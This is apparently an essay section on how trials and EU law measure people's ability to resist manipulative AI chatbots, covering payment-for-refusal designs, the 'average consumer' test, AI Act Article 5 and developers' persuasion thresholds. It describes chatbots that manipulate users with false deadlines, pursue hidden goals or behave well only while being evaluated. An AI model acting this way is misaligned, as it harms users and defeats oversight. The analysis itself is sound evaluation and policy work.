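This separates felt influence from conviction, but not from actual change. Both measures are self-reports, and a person can become more doubtful about a policy while still thinking that her original arguments were strong. Participants gave the ratings only after talking to the model, so the first rating already includes any effect of the first conversation. The study also had no control group that talked about something else. The researchers added a donation task, but participants only divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and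 a charity.

Participants who trusted language models more tended to report more change. The paper's title presents this as evidence of who can be persuaded, but these people may just be readier to credit a chatbot for their opinions. In the researchers' statistical model, measured characteristics of the people and conversations explained about 17% of the variation in reported change. Allowing each person their own typical level of reported change raised this to 55%, which suggests stable differences in how people answer. This could reflect how easily someone is influenced, or how far along a slider they usually click.

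A better test would compare how much people think they were influenced with the measured effect. Suppose people who talk to a persuasive chatbot end up agreeing with its position by an average of 12 points more than a control group, but say on average that it raised their agreement by 4 points. As a group, they underestimate its influence by 8 points. Researchers still couldn't identify which people were wrong, because they don't know the effect on each person. Even a perfectly accurate report of influence would show only how far someone moved, not whether she could have resisted.

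### Paying people to refuse

A trial can do what the policeman test only imagines, which is to change the incentive and see whether behaviour changes. Suppose a chatbot urges people to sign a petition. After the conversation, the researchers offer each person a randomly chosen payment for not signing. In this invented example, the results are as follows:

| Payment for refusing | Share who sign | Fall from the previous row |
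|---|---|---|
| £0 | 60% | |
| £1 | 45% | 15 points |
| £5 | 30% | 15 points |
| £20 | 10% | 20 points |

Of every 100 people, 60 would sign without a payment. If offering more money to refuse never makes anyone more willing to sign, 50 of those 60 would refuse for £20. Whatever the chatbot did to these 50, they could still refuse when they had a good enough reason.

The payments also show how strong the influence was. Half of those 60 people would refuse for £5, so the median payment needed for a refusal is £5. The average is unknown because nobody knows what the last ten would accept. Suppose a second chatbot also gets 60% of people to sign when there is no payment, but 55% still sign when they could earn £5 by refusing. The two chatbots would get the same score in an ordinary trial, although people find the second much harder to refuse.

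Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment already included a simple incentive of this kind, since participants kept any of their £1 bonus they did not donate. But the bonus was the same for everyone, so the experiment could not show how donations would have changed if refusing had been worth £5 or £20.

#### The last 10%

Some of the 10% who sign even when refusing would earn them £20 may be unable to resist. Others may think the petition matters more than £20, doubt that the researchers will pay, or not have read the offer.

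Larger payments would probably reduce the 10%, but would never prove that the remaining people could not refuse, because an even larger payment might have persuaded them to. The design can therefore set an upper limit on the share of people who were unable to resist, but it cannot show that the share is above zero. Because of sampling error, even if none of 500 people signed when offered £20 to refuse, the true share of signers could be as high as about 0.6%.

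The upper limit depends on the same questionable assumption as the policeman test, that the incentive reveals an ability the person already had. An exhausted man might rouse himself to refuse for £20 but be unable to do so for nothing, and in ordinary life nobody will offer him £20. The experiment shows that he could refuse if he had a strong enough reason, which is one meaning of "could have resisted", but not that he could have refused in the situation he would actually face.

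#### A control group for the payments

Some people would sign the petition without any persuasion. To allow for this, researchers could offer the same payments to a control group that has had a neutral conversation:

| Payment for refusing | Sign after persuasion | Sign after neutral chat | Effect of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| £1 | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| £5 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
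| £20 | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

At £20, the persuasive chatbot raises the share of signers by only 2 points. If it never puts anyone off signing, eight of the last ten people would have signed anyway, so we should not count them as unable to resist it.

It is still unclear whether the chatbot overwhelmed the remaining two or gave them such a good argument that they would rather sign than have £20. Honest persuasion can increase the amount a person would have to be paid to refuse, just as pressure can. Someone who learns that a charity saves children's lives may turn down £20 and be glad that she did, but by this measure she would appear to have been compelled.

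Lies can have the same effect. If a chatbot convinces a man that an investment will double his savings, offering him £20 to refuse will not stop him from investing. He may be capable of resisting pressure, but he doesn't know there is anything to resist. Fraud victims have a much larger incentive to refuse, because they would keep their savings, and when they don't refuse, it is usually because they believed the fraudster. Researchers would therefore need to examine the transcripts and what people came to believe, as well as the price.

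#### Choosing the payments

The same £20 is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Poor participants might therefore refuse more often and appear better able to resist the chatbot, when they were only responding to a stronger incentive. Setting payments in proportion to income would help when researchers compare groups.

Money can also put pressure on people. Faden and Beauchamp describe a poor mother of five who is offered $25 a day to take part in painful medical research. She finds the prospect horrifying and wishes nobody had made the offer, but she accepts. People disagree about whether such an offer takes away her control, but a large payment for refusing a chatbot could put some participants in a similar position.

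If participants hear about the payment before the conversation, they may treat the conversation as a game and ignore the chatbot from the start. Announcing the payment afterwards avoids this, but participants may still refuse because they think the researchers want them to. To estimate the size of this demand effect, researchers could tell another group that they hope people will refuse, without offering payment.

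Researchers could instead ask each person for the smallest payment that would make them refuse to sign. Suppose a participant says £8. The researchers then draw a payment at random. If it is £12, she must refuse and receives £12. If it is £5, she signs and receives nothing. This gives her a reason to be honest, because if she had said £15, she would have missed the £12 that she preferred to signing. The method gives a figure for each person, but thinking about the amount gives people time to reconsider, which may weaken the influence that the researchers are trying to measure.

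### What the share who yield can stand in for

Researchers cannot observe whether a person was able to resist, so they count how many people yield, which is close to what Faden and Beauchamp recommended for policy. The count shows how strong the pressure was only if people had a reason to refuse. Nearly everyone will hold a door open when a stranger asks, but that does not make the request irresistible. If nearly everyone gave a chatbot a password they knew they should keep secret, that would be much better evidence that its influence is hard to resist.

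With a suitable sample and control group, researchers can estimate how many people a chatbot is likely to influence from the share of participants who yield. That share also affects how much resistance we can reasonably expect from people. If nine in ten careful adults gave a chatbot their passwords, few of us would blame another careful adult for doing the same.

We cannot tell from the share of people who yield to a request whether a particular person could have resisted. If the share is 60%, every person might yield six times out of ten, depending on their mood, so everyone can sometimes resist. Or six people in ten might always yield and the other four never do. A trial that tests each person once would give 60% in both cases. Testing people repeatedly could help to separate these cases, provided that the repetition did not change their responses.

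The answer also depends on which group we count. Suppose 12% of all adults would pay if a chatbot threatened to stop talking to them, as would 35% of people over 70 and 60% of recently bereaved people over 70. The accountant belongs to all three groups, so each figure describes people like her in some respect. The narrowest group is probably the best guide, but it also has the fewest participants. Even if researchers found a hundred people exactly like her and all of them paid, they would know only that nobody had resisted. They could reasonably suspect that nobody was able to resist, but the trial would not have shown it.

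Institutions already accept similar substitutes when they cannot directly observe what is in people's minds. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* distinguishes between consent that a person gives autonomously and consent that satisfies the rules. In one of its examples, Carol, who is 19, agrees to give a kidney to her badly injured twin. She is well informed and has thought about the decision for years, so her consent is autonomous, but it is not legally effective because the age of consent to surgery in her state is 21. An age limit excludes some people who can consent autonomously, like Carol, but hospitals can check a patient's age far more easily than her autonomy.

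Using the share of people who yield as a measure involves the same compromise, and whether it is acceptable depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot needs to know how many users it would lead into harmful choices, and it can estimate this without knowing which of them could have resisted. But if the accountant asks for her subscription money back, arguing that she had no real choice, the fact that 12% of adults would also have paid does not settle her claim.

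## Which population do laws and developers' safety thresholds refer to?

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) bans unfair selling to consumers. Courts applying it judge a practice by its likely effect on an imagined "average consumer" or, in some cases, on the average member of a vulnerable group. If the accountant sued under this law, the judge would therefore mainly have to consider how other people would have responded to the chatbot. The EU's AI Act and AI companies' safety rules refer to other populations, or to none.

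### The average consumer

The directive's average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", allowing for social, cultural and linguistic differences. A practice is unfair if it falls short of the care we can expect from an honest trader and is likely to "materially distort" this consumer's behaviour. That means impairing their ability to make an informed decision so appreciably that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

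The directive leaves judges to decide how the average consumer would typically react, and specifies that this is "not a statistical test". The comparison with what would otherwise have happened therefore resembles an average treatment effect, but it does not average the responses of real consumers. Suppose half of a bank's customers skip the page explaining that an insurance policy is optional. A trial would include those customers in its average, but a judge might hold that a reasonably observant consumer reads the page.

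In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the law's average consumer has the cognitive biases of real consumers. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) describe the dispute in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*. An Italian bank offered people taking out loans insurance against unrelated risks. The insurance was optional, but the competition authority argued that the bank's presentation made the loan and the insurance look inseparable. The authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two contracts, and in 2019 it fined the bank €4.7 million.

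The Court accepted that biases can impair average consumers' decisions, since they are only "reasonably" observant. However, a practice is not unfair just because it risks creating a bias; it must be "duly established" that the practice materially distorts their behaviour in the specific situation. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the ruling, offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not in itself unfair, even if it is likely to create a framing bias.

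In *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, Poznański reads the judgment as allowing courts to change how they define the average consumer. Hinrichs and De Hert consider the change very cautious. They note that the Court did not treat vulnerability as a condition everyone shares, and they expect national courts to disagree about when a distortion is duly established.

A population test could help to establish whether offering a loan and insurance together affects the average customer's decision. Suppose researchers randomly assign borrowers to receive both offers at once or a week apart, and 40% of the first group buy the insurance but only 25% of the second. Making both offers at once then raises sales by 15 percentage points. But most borrowers would probably have made the same choice either way, and the law doesn't specify what percentage of customers a practice must affect to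 count as affecting the average customer.

### The average member of a vulnerable group

The directive has two exceptions for groups. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, judges consider the average member of that group. They do the same if all of the following are true:

- the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group;
- the group is particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity;
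- the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect.

These conditions would decide how a judge treated a sales chatbot like the earlier model A, which moved 2% of people by 30 points and everyone else by 3. If the 2% were people with dementia, the judge could assess the chatbot by its effect on them. If they had nothing in common except that they believed the chatbot, they would not be a clearly identifiable group, and the judge would have to consider the average consumer, who moved only 3 points.

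Credulity is therefore hard to apply as a criterion. The questionnaires that Sabour and colleagues tried did not reliably identify the people who were easiest to manipulate, and a trader can hardly foresee an effect on people it cannot identify. Age is much easier to use. A published trial that found a large effect on people over 70 would also make it harder for a company to claim that it could not have foreseen such an effect.

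The accountant's best argument might be that the company behind her chatbot used "undue influence". Under the directive, this means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. Judges must also consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair her judgement, and her husband's death could well qualify. But the trader has to be aware of the misfortune, and it is unclear whether a company is aware of something that a customer has told only its chatbot.

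A judge would still compare her with the average older consumer. In the invented figures above, 35% of people over 70 would pay when the chatbot threatened to stop talking to them. The judge could conclude from this that the average older consumer would refuse, though the directive doesn't require that a majority give in.

The directive also covers only commercial dealings with consumers. Most of the large persuasion trials concern political opinions, so they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would break this law.

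### Manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban isn't limited to selling. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

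The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each element of the ban. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines do not require a population test, but one could provide evidence on several elements.

#### The technique

The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. No human has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". In the Commission's view, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because people rate it higher when it uses them. Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the company has taken appropriate precautions.

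Researchers can learn more about a model's persuasion techniques from transcripts than from changes in users' beliefs, because they can count the false claims, invented deadlines and appeals to guilt in a transcript.

The ban also covers manipulation that people notice but may be unable to control or resist. *Power and dignity* (Zardiashvili, 2024), a thesis on online advertising, defines manipulation more narrowly, as hidden influence. The ban's broader scope again raises the problem of showing that somebody could not have resisted, and the share of people who yield is only a proxy for that.

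One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, behaves well and resumes its bad behaviour afterwards. Such a system could pass a trial before release, so researchers would also need to examine conversations from ordinary use.

#### The distorted behaviour and the impaired decision

The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission interprets this as requiring a substantial effect, but gives no minimum size. The effect need not have occurred yet if there is enough evidence that the system can cause it. That evidence can include scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life effects.

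Most trials measure whether people's decisions changed, not whether their ability to decide was impaired. According to the Commission, making an informed decision requires knowing the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI may affect one's own behaviour. Researchers could test this by asking people about a product's price and risks just before they decide. If people who had talked to a manipulative chatbot gave more wrong answers than the control group, that would be evidence of impairment.

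The choice of control group matters too, because lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. Suppose researchers randomly assign older people to one of three conversations about a funeral plan:

| Conversation | Share who buy the plan |
|---|---|
| Neutral chat about another subject | 5% |
| Open and accurate sales pitch | 12% |
| The same pitch with false deadlines | 20% |

The manipulative pitch raises sales by 15 percentage points compared with the neutral chat. But an honest pitch would raise them by 7 points, so only the other 8 are clearly due to the false deadlines. A trial with only a neutral control would overstate the effect of the banned technique.

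A trial can also miss harm if its control group talks to a chatbot with a hidden goal, because the comparison leaves out any damage done by the goal itself. In the trials by Akbulut and Sabour and their colleagues, telling a model with a hidden goal to use manipulative techniques often made little further difference. That doesn't make the persuasion lawful in either case, since lawful persuasion, in the Commission's account, involves openness about the AI's objectives.

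#### Whose behaviour counts?

Under the Commission's guidelines, when a system affects a group, authorities should consider an average individual within the targeted group, as in consumer law. But they may examine specific individuals instead if the average is hard to assess or uninformative. The Commission's examples are highly personalised manipulation and harmful effects on specific vulnerable groups.

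A population test suits the first approach well but the second poorly, because it cannot measure the effect on a single person. Someone investigating an individual case would have to rely on that person's conversations, circumstances and account of events, with the test as background evidence that such an effect is plausible.

#### Significant harm

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether harm counts as significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that encourages excessive exercise without rest or water. The average user might ignore this advice, but if certain users could reasonably be expected to follow it and have a heart attack, the ban would apply even though the provider never intended this.

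Trials can provide the least evidence on this element, because researchers cannot ethically cause such harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that smaller harms are still worth measuring because they can add up to a large harm to society. But a small loss may not meet the harm requirement in Article 5, however many people suffer it, because the Commission expects the effect on individuals to be significant in each case.

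Serious harm may also be too rare for a trial to detect. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. With a million users, it would harm about 100 people, yet a trial of 10,000 users would have a 37% chance of including no one who was seriously harmed. Harm that takes months to develop would be even harder to detect. Companies would need usage records and user reports as well as trials.

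A persuasion trial could still affect a company's liability, because authorities have to consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions. If it had found before release that its chatbot persuaded many people to stop taking a fictional medicine, it would struggle to argue that the same effect on real patients was unforeseeable. Avoiding such tests would not necessarily protect the company, because the standard covers what it could have foreseen as well as what it knew.

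### Exploiting vulnerability under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or particular social or economic circumstances. As with manipulation, the system must aim to distort behaviour materially or have that effect, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. But the ban does not require proof that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that these people's vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

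The list of vulnerabilities is narrower than it first appears:

| Person's situation | Does Article 5(1)(b) cover it? |
|---|---|
| Being a child or an older person | Yes, as age |
| Long-term mental or physical impairment | Yes, as disability |
| Extreme poverty | Yes, as a social or economic situation |
| Temporary unemployment or excessive debt | Possibly, even though it may pass |
| Loneliness | No, because anyone may experience it |

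Although the accountant is 75, this provision may not protect her. Her vulnerability must be *due to* her age, but a chatbot that exploits her loneliness might exploit a lonely man of 40 in the same way. Article 5(1)(a) would probably fit her case better, since it can cover the exploitation of loneliness if the system uses a manipulative technique. A trial that recruited older people without recording whether they were lonely could not distinguish the effect of age from that of loneliness.

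A larger effect on a listed group does not show exploitation either, because older people might respond more strongly to a chatbot that treated everyone alike. Researchers could test for different treatment by giving the chatbot customers who differ only in age, as in the earlier test with a bereaved customer. If it invented more deadlines for a 75-year-old than for a 35-year-old, that would be much stronger evidence of exploitation than a difference in sales.

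A chatbot can target customers by age without knowing their age if it uses a proxy. The Commission gives the example of advertising predatory loans in low-income postcodes, where the postcode stands in for poverty. A biased system that disadvantages poor people by accident doesn't automatically exploit them, but it may if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, and fails to correct it. A subgroup's test results could then matter mainly as evidence of what the company knew.

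### Developers' thresholds

AI companies set some limits of their own. A safety threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a company has agreed to do something, such as add safeguards or delay a release. For persuasion, the major companies have taken quite different approaches, and the EU has a voluntary code that asks them to assess manipulation:

| Rule | Population | Comparison | Result that triggers action |
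|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's manipulation level | None specified | None specified for the level; information cards in the trials | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause severe harm; no number given |
| OpenAI's original framework, 2023 | "Almost anyone" at the highest level | Human-written content at a lower level | Persuading people to act against their natural interests |
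| OpenAI's revised framework, 2025 | None | None | None for persuasion |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2024 | None | None | None for persuasion |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | None specified | Criteria set by each company |

#### Google DeepMind

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. The level concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, potentially causing severe harm.

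The company's evidence comes from trials in which Akbulut and colleagues compared crowd workers who talked to Gemini with others who read information cards. The documents released with Gemini 3 Pro in 2025 contained earlier results from this work. Akbulut and colleagues later added counts of manipulative techniques and detailed results by subject and country.

It is not clear how to use results like these to make a decision about the threshold. An odds ratio of 3 compared with the cards could mean a great deal of harm in one setting and none in another. The ratio also depends on how persuasive the cards were.

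King reports that the company is exploring ethical ways to test higher-stakes conversations in which users may be more susceptible, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs. These tests would not by themselves show how the results differ for people who are old, ill or dependent on a chatbot.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, included levels for persuasion. At the highest level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interests. This resembles irresistibility, but it concerns how many people would give in rather than whether a particular person could refuse. A test for this level would have to give participants a real reason to refuse, so getting them to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity would not be enough.

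This standard was also very demanding. A chatbot that persuaded 2% of its users to hand over their savings could ruin thousands of people and still fall far short of persuading "almost anyone".

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework reserved tracking for risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion is hard to match to these criteria because one conversation usually has a small effect that fades. But the harm may be permanent if someone sends money to a fraudster before the effect fades.

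The alternative measures can prevent harm without a persuasion score. For example, a ban on using ChatGPT for political campaigning applies regardless of how persuasive the model is. But OpenAI gave up its commitment to respond if a trial showed that a new model had become much more persuasive.

In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could pose risks, but it considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. It has still studied persuasion, in a 2024 experiment with written arguments and a later analysis of Claude conversations. Neither study specified a level of persuasion or harm at which Anthropic would have to withhold a model.

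#### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with certain duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which concerns the most advanced models, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess, and describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Companies define for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

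For large populations, the average effect is a sensible place to start. High-stakes decision-makers are much harder to test. People such as finance ministers and heads of central banks are unlikely to sign up for a paid online study, and there are too few of them for a large trial. They may be no easier to persuade than anyone else, but a single bad decision by one of them could harm millions of people who never used the chatbot.
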